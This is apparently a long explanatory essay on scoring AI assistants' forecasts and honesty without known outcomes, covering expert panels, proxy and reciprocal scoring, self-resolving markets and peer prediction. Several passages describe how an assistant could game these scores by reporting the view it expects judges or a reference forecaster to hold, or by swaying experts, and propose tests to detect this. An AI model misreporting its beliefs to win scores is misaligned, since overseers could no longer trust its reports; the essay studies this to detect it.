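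These models are also still weak. On a test of difficult school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%, Luo and colleagues' model got 27.9% right and the 1930 model 35.6%. If such a model gave continental drift a low probability, the reason might be that it couldn't follow the argument. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes models with more recent cutoffs, trained for financial research, and treats the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound on how predictable events were. The same caution applies to science, where only a model's success would be informative. Larger models may help, and Levine and colleagues estimate that enough historical text exists to train one about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

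Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed the best-known test of this kind. He would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would regard success as proof of artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes testing whether an AI system can rediscover known breakthroughs.

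Both proposals test discovery, but a tester could use the same kind of model to score confidence. Luo and colleagues' model, for example, has a cutoff before Wegener's 1915 book, so the tester could give it a summary of his evidence and ask how likely the theory is to be true, and how likely geologists are to accept it by 1930 and by 1980. The questions would also have to include theories that failed. If they covered only famous outsiders who proved right, a model that always backed the outsider would score very well. The tester knows how each dispute ended and could easily give this away in the summary, for instance by leaving out objections that later proved wrong.

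### Language models and panels of economists

Comparing models with current experts is much faster. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with panels of leading academic economists polled between 2011 and 2026, using 45,983 individual responses to 885 propositions. The economists and models chose one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and stated their confidence from 1 to 10. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer versions have since replaced.

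The models gave the economists' most common answer between 45% (Grok 4.1) and 65% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) of the time, compared with 52% for the economists. An exact match is a strict standard, because an economist who strongly agrees counts as wrong if most colleagues only agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the most common answer exactly on 59% of the propositions but was within one step of it on 97%.

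Match rates fell on propositions from after 2019, but when Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided and uncertain the economists were, about three quarters of the trend disappeared and the rest was no longer statistically significant. The drop is therefore weaker evidence that the models were repeating opinions from their training text. The models did worse mainly where the economists disagreed, so a tester who drops split votes leaves out the questions on which models are least reliable.

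The models' average confidence was 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. Gürdal and Torul treated these ratings as probabilities of matching the most common answer, so 7 out of 10 counted as 70%. GPT-5.2 was the best calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.238. But it matched the most common answer 63.6% of the time, so stating 63.6% for every proposition would have scored slightly better, at 0.231. The economists scored 0.321, and the most confident of them matched their colleagues less often than those with moderate confidence.

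Gürdal and Torul suggest that the most confident economists tend to be those who hold minority views. This is a problem for the standard, because an economist who is sure the majority is wrong counts as badly calibrated even if later evidence proves her right. The prompt also asked the models to answer as expert economists, not to predict a vote, so a model that disagreed with the panel would have lost points even if it had followed the prompt.

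### Anticipating tomorrow's experts

Agreement with today's experts is weak evidence of good judgment because their opinions are in the training data. A model can match a panel by repeating what economists have written. Comparing a model's errors before and after its training cutoff partly tests for this, since the model can't have read opinions published after the cutoff. In Gürdal and Torul's study, Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors jumped by about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale just after its cutoff, while Claude 3 Haiku's showed no clear change. Both models are old, and experts often repeat earlier opinions about new propositions, so the test can't rule out copying.

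Models can even agree with conclusions that experts have since abandoned. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a case in which OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, confidently presented an invalidated scientific claim without properly accounting for the correction.

To anticipate a change in expert opinion, an assistant needs information that the current consensus doesn't reflect. But it can also score well by repeating that consensus, because most opinions don't change within a few years. Suppose experts now endorse 100 claims and will abandon 10 of them within five years. An assistant that gives each claim a 90% chance of remaining endorsed gets a Brier score of 0.09. A second assistant picks out 10 doubtful claims, of which 5 will be abandoned, and gives each a 50% chance. It gives the other 90 claims a 94% chance, and 5 of those are also abandoned.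 The second assistant found half of the reversals by singling out a tenth of the claims, but its Brier score is only a little better, at 0.072.

The tester should therefore report how much better an assistant scores than one that only repeats the current consensus. Scoring only the 10 claims that experts later rejected would be a mistake, because an assistant that doubted everything would look perfect. The tester also needs many claims, since a difference of 0.018 could easily be luck in a small sample.

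### When the experts rely on the assistant

A panel's verdict is useful only if it is independent of the assistant's answer. If experts ask the assistant about a claim before voting, its answer can create the consensus that later confirms it.

A few experts who adopt the assistant's answer can change a panel's verdict. Suppose nine experts vote by simple majority and each is right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, they will endorse a false claim about 27% of the time. If the assistant endorses the claim and three of the experts adopt its answer, only two of the other six need to make the same mistake for the claim to win a majority. The chance of a false endorsement then rises to about 77%, which improves the assistant's score although its judgment is no better.

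Using different assistants may not restore independence, because models often make the same mistakes, as they did in laboratory tests by Tu and colleagues. A model can also influence experts indirectly, through papers and reviews that other researchers wrote with its help.

In the trial with Van Nostrand, the organisers wanted her to use the forecasters' sources without being swayed by their estimates, so they gave her the comments with all probabilities and opinions removed. After reaching her conclusions, she could see everything and revise them, and she changed none. But the forecasters had chosen which sources to mention, and the organisers acknowledged that this could make the forecasters' predictions self-fulfilling.

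The tester can keep an AI assistant's forecast sealed and ask the experts to vote before they consult any model. The tester can also measure the assistant's influence by showing its answer to a random half of the panel. If 75% of that half endorse the claim and only 50% of the others do, the answer probably swayed some votes, though a small panel could produce that gap by chance. This comparison can't detect influence that reached both halves years earlier through the literature, or correct for an assistant that steered researchers towards certain experiments.

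### Whether consensus is a good enough standard

Hanson argued for relying on consensus because almost everyone who carefully studies the evidence on a well-posed scientific question eventually favors the same answer. He defined progress as the speed at which opinion converges on that answer, and doubted that opinion converges this way on moral or religious questions. On this view, a late enough verdict is a good substitute for the truth. For broad theories, there may be no alternative to consensus, because an experiment settles the question only once researchers accept its design and interpretation.

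The main objection, which comes from Hanson's own criticism of academia, is that if researchers gain by following fashion, a panel of researchers will reward fashionable predictions. Hanson could answer that a century is long enough for fashions to pass, and that bettors needn't wait for the panel's conclusion because they can sell their bets once opinion starts to move. But AI developers need scores within months or a few years. Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that doctors give up ineffective practices slowly and with resistance, so a panel that votes soon after the decisive evidence appears may still endorse the old view.

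Later expert consensus is a reasonable standard for questions where evidence accumulates quickly and experts have little stake in the answer. It is a poor standard for claims that threaten the experts' own methods, where an assistant's independent judgment would be most valuable. Training an assistant on consensus scores alone would teach it to suppress that judgment.

A good consensus score is ambiguous evidence of honesty. An assistant can earn one by sincerely agreeing with the experts, or by predicting their verdict and presenting it as its own belief. A tester can learn more by asking separately how likely a claim is to be true and how likely experts are to endorse it. An assistant that thinks experts sometimes err should usually give different probabilities for the two. If it says that experts are wrong 20% of the time but always gives the same probability for both, it either hasn't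 thought the questions through or is presenting one answer as the other.

The tester can also vary who will judge. In half of a set of fresh conversations, the tester tells the assistant that interpretability researchers will vote on the explanation, and in the other half that developers of safety tests will. The tester also says that the panel was chosen at random, so the choice is no evidence about whether the explanation is true. An honest assistant may change its forecast of the vote but should give about the same probability that the explanation is true. If that probability shifts towards each panel's likely view across many claims, the assistant is probably reporting what it expects the judges to approve. A stable probability is weaker evidence of honesty, because an assistant could give every panel the same conventional view without believing it.

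## Scoring against other forecasters instead of the outcome

Expert panels can take years to reach a verdict. A tester who wants a score sooner can compare the assistant's forecast with someone else's forecast of the same claim. That forecast serves as the proxy outcome, and how well it works depends mostly on what the other forecaster knows.

### Why matching answers hides knowledge

The simplest method rewards two respondents when their answers match. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used this method in a computer game for labelling images. Two players see the same picture, describe it separately and score points if their descriptions match. The game bans some words and pairs players at random to prevent collusion.

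Lehmann explains that this reward discourages players from reporting anything that only they know. Suppose a picture shows a lynx, and one player recognises it as an Iberian lynx. She doubts that her partner can identify the species, so she does better to write "lynx". Waggoner and Chen proved that such games can at best elicit common knowledge. The exception is a player who gives the more specific answer because she wrongly assumes that most people know what she knows.

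An assistant can also score better by misreporting its belief when it is scored against another forecaster's probability. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance between the two forecasts, and both forecasters start at 50% on a claim. Each then receives a separate piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. The assistant's evidence is favourable, so it now believes the claim with 70% confidence. The probability that the other forecaster's evidence is also favourable is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. The other forecaster will report 70% if it is favourable and 30% if it is not, so the assistant should expect a forecast of 0.58 × 70% + 0.42 × 30%, or about 53%. The assistant's best report is therefore 53%, which hides most of what it learned from its evidence.

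### Scoring against the average forecast

Proxy scoring compares each report with a combined forecast, called the proxy, instead of a single partner's report. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studies a version of the Brier score with the penalty (p − r)², where p is the report and r is the proxy. It proves that this score is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true probability of the event, even if it is wrong on any single question.

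A plain average of forecasts can fail this condition. If a thousand forecasters each hold a separate piece of evidence like the assistant's, their average will be about 58% when the claim is true and 42% when it is false. The assistant therefore still expects an average of 0.7 × 58% + 0.3 × 42%, or 53%. Averaging removes the randomness of relying on a single partner, but each forecast still starts from 50% and moves only as far as one piece of evidence justifies.

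Witkowski and colleagues move the average forecast a away from 50% by replacing it with a²/(a² + (1 − a)²), which turns 58% into 66%. The right size of this adjustment depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If they have all read the same report, their agreement adds no evidence and the average should stay the same. For language models trained on much of the same text, the right adjustment would be hard to determine.

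Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on a geopolitical tournament with 426 forecasters and 98 questions. They compared pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. With 30 questions, proxy scores identified the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on the real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome-based scores, presumably because scores based on so few outcomes depend heavily on luck. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to reliably separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones, so even an imperfect early signal could be useful.

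This test shows that proxy scores can rank people who were trying to predict events, but it provides little evidence about how people behave when the proxy determines their reward. Lehmann reviews some later experiments on that question. In a 2025 study of unlikely events by Atanasov and colleagues, proxy scoring improved accuracy over no scoring by about as much as the Brier score did. An earlier study rewarded people for predicting Australian box office revenues close to the group's median. They beat random guessing but were much less accurate than on other questions, which the researchers scored against the real outcomes. The two sets of questions may also have differed in difficulty, so it isn't clear how much of this gap the scoring caused.

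Testers can also use proxy scores to supplement a short record. Atanasov and colleagues (2023) scored resolved questions against their outcomes and open questions against a proxy. The combined scores predicted forecasters' final accuracy better than scores from the resolved questions alone, although the advantage shrank as more questions resolved. The proxy scores barely predicted accuracy in one dataset but predicted it very well in the other. Lehmann points out that Atanasov and colleagues don't explain the difference.

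### Groups that predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for questions that may never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two separate teams, and rewards each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median forecast.

Forecasters who are scored against each other may all settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A lazy answer is zero, a quick search gives 100 million, and careful modelling gives 500 million. If they win a prize only when all three agree, they can win with any of these answers, and nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling,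 and expect it to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do it too in order to win.

A forecaster with private information may still withhold it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But one discovery changes the median only if whoever finds the article convinces many teammates. Their mathematical model also omits the pull towards a common starting point, because it assumes that forecasters have no prior view. Under that assumption, each forecaster expects the others to agree with her on average, but the assistant with 70% confidence could not expect this.

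In the main experiment, 1,284 online participants made ten forecasts about the end of June 2021, on subjects such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three incentives. One group competed for $100 prizes based on the real outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a random draw for the money.

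The main measure compared each participant's median forecast with the outcome. Scores are in units of the control group's standard deviation, and lower is better. The typical participant scored −0.53 with outcome scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The first two scores were statistically indistinguishable, and both were clearly better than the control group's. On a second measure, which also used participants' estimates of the range of likely values, outcome scoring did somewhat better than reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

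Lehmann objects that participants in this experiment predicted a separate panel, so it didn't really test two groups predicting each other. The participants had good reason to consider the panel more accurate than themselves, and the superforecasters on it competed on real outcomes. The result is therefore good evidence that people will work as hard to match a trusted, well-informed reference as to match reality. It is weaker evidence that two equally skilled teams would work as hard when each depends on the other.

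In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues then had two such teams separately estimate how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US Covid deaths. The teams' rankings of the policies for that year had a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast of deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000, so at least half the forecasters were too low by about 99,000 or more. A ranking of policies can be right even if the forecast total is wrong, but the teams' agreement did not prevent a large error in the same direction.

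### A market that ends at random

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, give the reference forecaster more information by design. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then replaces the outcome, and the organiser pays each earlier forecaster

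r ln(p / s) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p) / (1 − s)),

where p is her forecast, s is the one just before it and r is the last one. The formula rewards her for improving on the previous forecast, as judged by the last. Suppose she raises the market's forecast from 50% to 70%. If the market ends at 80%, she earns 0.8 × ln 1.4 + 0.2 × ln 0.6, or about 0.17. If it ends at 40%, she loses about 0.17.

The last few forecasters have nobody far enough after them to serve as a reference, so the organiser pays them a flat fee. Because the market ends at random, no forecaster knows in advance whether she will be one of them. If the market has a 1% chance of ending after each forecast, it will receive 100 forecasts on average. If the flat fee goes to the last 45 forecasters, each forecaster then has a 64% chance of being paid by the formula instead.

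A better-informed reference can replace the truth because the forecaster expects the reference's forecast to move towards the truth as the reference gains evidence. In the earlier example, the assistant believes 70% but expects someone with one separate piece of evidence to forecast only 53% on average. It should expect about 65% from someone with ten pieces and 68% from someone with 20. A reference with unlimited evidence would know the answer, so the assistant would expect the reference's forecast to be 70% on average, which matches the assistant's own belief.

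In the market, the reference also sees the forecaster's own report. If she reports honestly and the reference believes her, her best guess of its forecast is her own belief, because she has no reason to expect the remaining evidence to point one way or the other. But she can mislead it. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market stands at 50% and a forecaster can receive either weak evidence against the claim, lowering her belief to 49%, or strong evidence for it, raising her belief to 99%. She receives the weak evidence, and the reference is the next forecaster, who knows almost nothing. If the organiser pays only for agreement, using r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p), where p is her report and r is the reference's, honesty earns her −0.693. If she says 99%, the reference believes her and says about 99% too, and she earns −0.055.

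A forecaster has less influence on the final forecast used to score her when more forecasters with their own evidence report in between. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that her influence shrinks exponentially as their number grows. If each piece of evidence points the right way 70% of the time, their formula guarantees that 45 later pieces keep the expected final forecast within one percentage point of her belief, even if she lies. If each piece is right only 55% of the time, the guarantee requires about 460 pieces.

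They then proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that all forecasters are rational, care only about their expected payment and start from the same prior. Different evidence must lead to different beliefs, so that later forecasters can infer what an earlier one saw. Each forecaster's evidence must be neither almost worthless nor almost conclusive. Forecasters' evidence must also be independent once the truth is fixed, so that they don't all make the same mistake.

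There are also dishonest equilibria. In one, everyone repeats the same number and nobody gains by changing it, but nobody after the first forecaster receives a payment. A variant that scores each forecaster against the one a fixed, even number of places later has a much worse equilibrium. Forecasters could alternate between 0% and 100%, so that each contradicts the previous forecast, matches the one she is scored against and collects an infinite payment. Scoring everyone against a single final forecaster limits how much the organiser can lose.

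### Evidence from markets without outcomes

Srinivasan and colleagues didn't run an experiment, but others have tested simpler markets that pay according to the closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij found in *Self-resolving Information Markets* that such markets were practically as accurate on average as ordinary ones. Participants traded play money on the share of black balls in an urn. Lehmann notes that very few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have realised that their market worked differently. In a smaller 2012 experiment with 78 people, three kinds of self-resolving market did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and none of the three did better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

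A real replication project also ended up using final prices. In *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (Forsell et al., 2019), psychologists bet on whether 24 published findings would replicate, and the markets predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. According to Lehmann, the replications took much longer than expected, so the organisers paid the traders according to the final prices. None of the psychologists objected, which suggests that they considered this fair. But they traded believing that the replications would decide their payments, so their accuracy isn't evidence that people forecast well when they know they will be paid according to the final price.

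### Who could know more than a strong model

For an AI assistant, the easiest reference forecaster to obtain is the same model with more time and tools. It can start with all the information the assistant had, then search the literature or run experiments. The two sets of forecasts can also be compared without knowing any outcomes. If the assistant gives each of 100 claims a 70% chance, the better-informed version should raise some of these forecasts and lower others, but their average should stay near 70%. If the average falls to 55%, the first forecasts were too high by the standard of the later ones, either because the assistant exaggerated its confidence or because it misjudged its evidence.

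The extra resources must provide new evidence. In the earlier tests of experiment prediction, records of past results helped but longer reasoning didn't, so more time to think may only produce another opinion based on the same evidence. A market of 45 copies of one model would have a similar problem, because copies that have read the same papers don't supply 45 independent pieces of evidence.

A tester can score an assistant's forecast against that of a later model, which may have been trained on results that didn't exist when the assistant made its forecast. The tester has to wait for the later model, but not for the question to resolve. The later model's training data may also include the assistant's answers, or papers that relied on them. Choosing a model from another developer reduces this risk, though the two models may still share mistakes.

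A human team is less likely to share a model's particular mistakes, but it may know less. On short-term forecasting questions, the best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. An assistant that knows more than the team scores better by reporting the view it expects the team to hold than by reporting its own. The tester could show the team the assistant's evidence without its probability, but the assistant could influence the team by choosing what evidence to include.

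A weaker forecaster can therefore be a better reference than a stronger one. For example, a team with access to unpublished experimental results could be a better choice than a more capable model that has read the same papers as the assistant.

### When the reference makes the same mistake

Suppose an assistant and its reference both rely on papers that share a hidden flaw. Both give each of 100 claims a 70% chance of being true, but only 40 are true. The assistant's penalty against the reference is zero, although its Brier score against the truth would be 0.33. A second assistant notices the flaw and gives each claim a 40% chance. Its Brier score would be better, at 0.24, but its penalty against the reference is 0.3², or 0.09. A developer who trained on the penalty against the reference would favour the assistant that missed the flaw.

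Errors in the reference do much less harm when they cancel out. Suppose the reference gives 30% for a random half of the claims and 50% for the rest, so it is always ten points away from the true rate of 40%. The assistant that gives 40% now gets an average penalty of 0.01, and the one that gives 70% gets 0.10, so the proxy ranks them correctly.

Like a panel's predictable error, a shared error discourages honest reporting by an assistant that has detected it. Suppose the second assistant's own estimate is 40%, and it assigns a 25% chance to the reference detecting the flaw and also reporting 40%, and a 75% chance to the reference reporting 70%. The assistant's best report is then 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 70% = 62.5%, rather than its own estimate of 40%.

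A tester can use settled questions to check whether the assistant and the reference tend to err in the same direction on the same claims. If they do, the tester should expect the proxy score to miss similar errors on open questions. If they don't, the reference is more trustworthy, but open questions may still depend on papers whose flaws nobody has discovered yet.

### Telling honest reports from predictions of the reference

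Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict other people's forecasts, so the 53% in the earlier example would be an honest prediction of those forecasts, but not an honest estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. People don't always distinguish between the two. After the Covid tournament, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey told Karger and colleagues that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. On average, they put the difference at about 15%.

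A good proxy score, like a good consensus score, doesn't show whether the assistant is honest, but with a proxy score the tester can control what information the reference has. In a set of fresh conversations, the tester gives the assistant an unpublished experiment log that should raise its confidence in a claim from 50% to 70%. The tester says in half of the conversations that the reference has also read the log, and in the other half that it hasn't. The log is equally good evidence in both cases, so an honest assistant should give the same probability that the claim is true. If it says 70% when told that the reference has read the log and 53% when told that it hasn't, it is probably predicting the reference's answer.

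An assistant that says 70% whether or not the reference has the log loses about 0.03 in expected score when the reference lacks it. Accepting this loss is better evidence of honesty than a good score would be, if the assistant understood the scoring rule and had a reason to care about its score.

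## How peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum work

Peer prediction can score an assistant's report using the report of a peer who knows no more than the assistant does. Two honest reviewers of the same research claim are both more likely to be impressed if the claim is true, so one reviewer's report helps predict the other's. Peer prediction rewards a report for how well it helps predict the peer's report, rather than for matching it.

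### Turning a report into a prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser worked out the basic method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The scorer must know in advance how often each combination of honest reports occurs. Suppose, borrowing the paper's numbers for product reviews, that half of all claims are true and that a reviewer gets a favourable impression of 85% of true claims and 45% of false ones. If two reviewers judge each claim independently, both impressions are favourable with probability 0.5 × 0.85² + 0.5 × 0.45², or 46.25%. Both are unfavourable 16.25% of the time, and the reviewers disagree in the remaining 37.5%.

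Each reviewer has a favourable impression 65% of the time. When she does, her peer also has one with probability 46.25/65, or 71%. When her impression is unfavourable, the probability that her peer's is favourable falls to 18.75/35, or 54%.

The reviewer reports only "favourable" or "unfavourable". The scorer converts her report into the corresponding prediction about her peer, 71% or 54%, then applies a proper scoring rule with the peer's report as the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, the possible scores are:

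| Her report | Score if the peer reports "favourable" | Score if the peer reports "unfavourable" |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
| Unfavourable | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.77 |

Suppose her impression is unfavourable. If the scorer rewarded matching answers, she would report "favourable", because her peer probably will. Under peer prediction, an honest report has an average score of 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.77) = −0.69, compared with −0.76 for a false one. If her impression is favourable, the average scores are −0.60 for an honest report and −0.67 for a false one.

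The general proof follows from the definition of a proper scoring rule. If the peer is honest, the reviewer's honest report leads the scorer to the prediction she would make herself, while a false report leads to one she considers worse. The only other requirement is that different impressions imply different predictions about the peer. Miller and colleagues show that this condition can fail only by coincidence.

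The method can also score coarse confidence reports. For a question with two possible answers, such as whether a claim is true, Miller and colleagues divide the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bands and ask each reviewer which band contains her probability. The scorer uses the middle of that band to predict the peer's band, then scores the prediction with a quadratic rule similar to the Brier score. If her peer is honest, a reviewer who is 70% confident does best by choosing the band that contains 70%. Miller and colleagues left open whether this also works for questions with more than two possible answers.

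The rewards may need to be large. In the example, reading the claim carefully and reporting honestly raises a reviewer's expected score by only 0.024 over saying "favourable" without reading. If she values the effort of careful reading at $10, each point must pay more than about $415 to make reading worthwhile. Multiplying all the scores by a constant can raise the rewards enough without affecting the incentive for honesty.

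### The Bayesian truth serum

A scorer who wants opinions on a new research claim will rarely know figures like 85% and 45%. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets the missing information from the respondents. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer k scores

ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α Σ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ),

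where the sum runs over all the possible answers j. Here x is the actual share of respondents who chose an answer, y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and p is the respondent's own prediction. The positive number α sets the weight of the second term.

The first term, the information score, rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of respondents choose an answer that the group predicted 20% would choose, each of them scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The other 70%, whose answer the group predicted 80% would choose, each score ln 0.875, or about −0.13.

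The second term, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. If the actual split is 30% to 70%, someone who predicted 20% to 80% gets 0.3 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.7 ln(0.8/0.7), or about −0.03. If everyone made this prediction, the average information score would be about 0.03, which exactly cancels the prediction score when α is 1. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which adapts the method to language models, notes that the scores always sum to zero at this weight.

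The information score rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about how common that opinion is. In the earlier example, a reviewer with an unfavourable impression expects 46% of the others to share it, while reviewers with a favourable impression expect only 29% of the others to have an unfavourable one. The first reviewer therefore expects the group as a whole to underestimate how common her answer is. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer with a favourable impression.

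With a large group of honest reviewers, the information scores would be:

| Claim | Answer | Actual share | Group's prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Favourable | 85% | 68% | 0.22 |
| True | Unfavourable | 15% | 31% | −0.73 |
| False | Favourable | 45% | 61% | −0.30 |
| False | Unfavourable | 55% | 37% | 0.38 |

A reviewer with an unfavourable impression thinks the claim is 79% likely to be false. She expects a score of 0.79 × 0.38 + 0.21 × (−0.73), or 0.15, if she reports her impression, and −0.19 if she reports the opposite. If the claim is true, her honest answer scores −0.73. Under this method, honest reporting scores best on average, so a low score on one question is poor evidence of lying.

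*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) offers another interpretation of the score. An honest respondent's average score measures how much her answer reveals beyond the answer of one randomly chosen peer. If it reveals nothing more, her average score is zero.

The Bayesian truth serum requires a fixed list of answers. To use it for confidence reports, a tester would have to offer ranges, such as 60% to 80%, and ask each respondent to predict how many others will choose each range.

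### The surprisingly popular rule

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to try to find the right answer. Its "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that received more votes than the respondents predicted. The rule doesn't reward respondents, whereas the truth serum rewards them individually without declaring any answer correct.

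In one study, most people wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60% of people say "yes" when this is false, and 90% would say "yes" if it were true. People who know these rates but not the answer will predict that between 60% and 90% say "yes". The actual share is 60%, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule correctly selects it.

Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where respondents mostly predicted that votes would be nearly even.

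Prelec and colleagues also showed why confidence reports alone can't replace respondents' predictions about one another. In their example, two thirds of respondents say yes with 67% confidence and one third say no with 83% confidence. Two questions can produce these same votes and confidences even though the right answer is yes to one and no to the other. The questions differ in what the respondents all knew beforehand, and their predictions reveal this difference.

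With ideal respondents, the rule selects the answer that the available evidence best supports, but misleading evidence can still make that answer wrong. The rule gives respondents no incentive to be honest. Someone who wants an answer to win can predict that few people will choose it, which makes its actual support more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents with the truth serum to discourage this.

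### Small groups and repeated questions

The truth serum needs a large group, and how large depends on beliefs the scorer doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example in which the serum fails with three people. In that case, Prelec's formula for small groups estimates the share of people giving each answer from a single answer. A respondent whose honest answer is yes expects to score −0.45 if she says yes and 0.30 if she says no.

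Their own version works with three or more people, but only for yes-or-no questions. Suppose one respondent says yes, and another predicts that 34% of people will say yes. The scorer raises this prediction to 68% because the first respondent said yes. If she had said no, the scorer would have lowered it by the same amount, to 0%. The scorer then scores the adjusted prediction against a third person's answer.

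A respondent who honestly favours yes has evidence that the second person lacked, so she thinks the right prediction is above 34%. Moving the prediction up therefore brings it closer to her own estimate than moving it down would, and the quadratic rule gives the closer prediction a better expected score. In Witkowski and Parkes' example, an honest report scores 0.79 on average and a dishonest one 0.66. They also developed a version that doesn't require respondents to share a starting belief. Each respondent instead makes predictions both before and after seeing her evidence.

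Other methods use several similar questions instead of asking for predictions. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes a scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh for yes-or-no answers. Two reviewers each gain a point if they agree on one claim, and each lose a point if the first reviewer's answer on a second claim matches the other's answer on a third. The penalty removes the benefit of always giving the popular answer.

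In the running example, two honest reviewers give the same answer 62.5% of the time when they judge the same claim and 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²) when they judge different claims, so they earn 0.08 points on average. If both always say "favourable", they gain one point and lose one, which leaves them with zero. Someone who answers at random also averages zero.

The Correlated Agreement method extends this scheme to questions with more than two answers. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), it needs only two people and two questions, but the scorer has to know which pairs of answers tend to occur together. With enough questions, the scorer can estimate this from the reports. The method's guarantee is weaker, since other strategies that use a respondent's evidence may score as high as honesty.

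Another method tabulates two respondents' answers. Suppose that, on ten claims, both say yes to five, both say no to three, and each says yes once when the other says no. The scorer multiplies the two agreement counts and subtracts the product of the two disagreement counts, giving 5 × 3 − 1 × 1, or 14. If one respondent always says yes, the result is zero. The scorer does this for two separate sets of claims and multiplies the results.

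Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, apply this score to language models. They state that with at least two respondents and four questions, honesty maximises a respondent's expected score whatever strategies the others use. But if a peer ignores the evidence, every strategy scores zero on average, so honesty is no better than guessing. The proof also requires that the questions are similar and that respondents treat each question in the same way.

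| Method | Respondents | Questions | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic peer prediction | 2 | 1 | The scorer knows how likely each combination of honest reports is |
| Bayesian truth serum | Many | 1 | Respondents share a starting belief and predict the group's answers |
| Witkowski and Parkes' version | 3 | 1 | The same, with yes-or-no answers |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme | 2 | 3 | Similar yes-or-no questions on which honest answers tend to agree |
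| Correlated Agreement | 2 | 2 | Similar questions, and the scorer knows which answers tend to occur together |
| Product of two answer tables | 2 | 4 | Similar questions and a fixed way of answering them |

Methods that need several questions work better for a panel judging a hundred comparable research claims than for one judging a single theory. The scorer doesn't need to know the starting belief, because these methods assume that what the scorer learns from one claim also applies to the others.

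### Dishonest strategies that also pay

All these methods make honesty an equilibrium, but there are usually other equilibria too. In the basic example, two reviewers who always say "favourable" each score −0.34, better than the −0.63 they would average if both were honest. Neither has a reason to change, because switching to "unfavourable" alone would lower that reviewer's score to −0.62.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how to give honesty a higher payoff than every other equilibrium when answers are yes-or-no. The method slightly modifies peer prediction and uses a carefully chosen scoring rule. But the scorer still has to know the respondents' starting belief.

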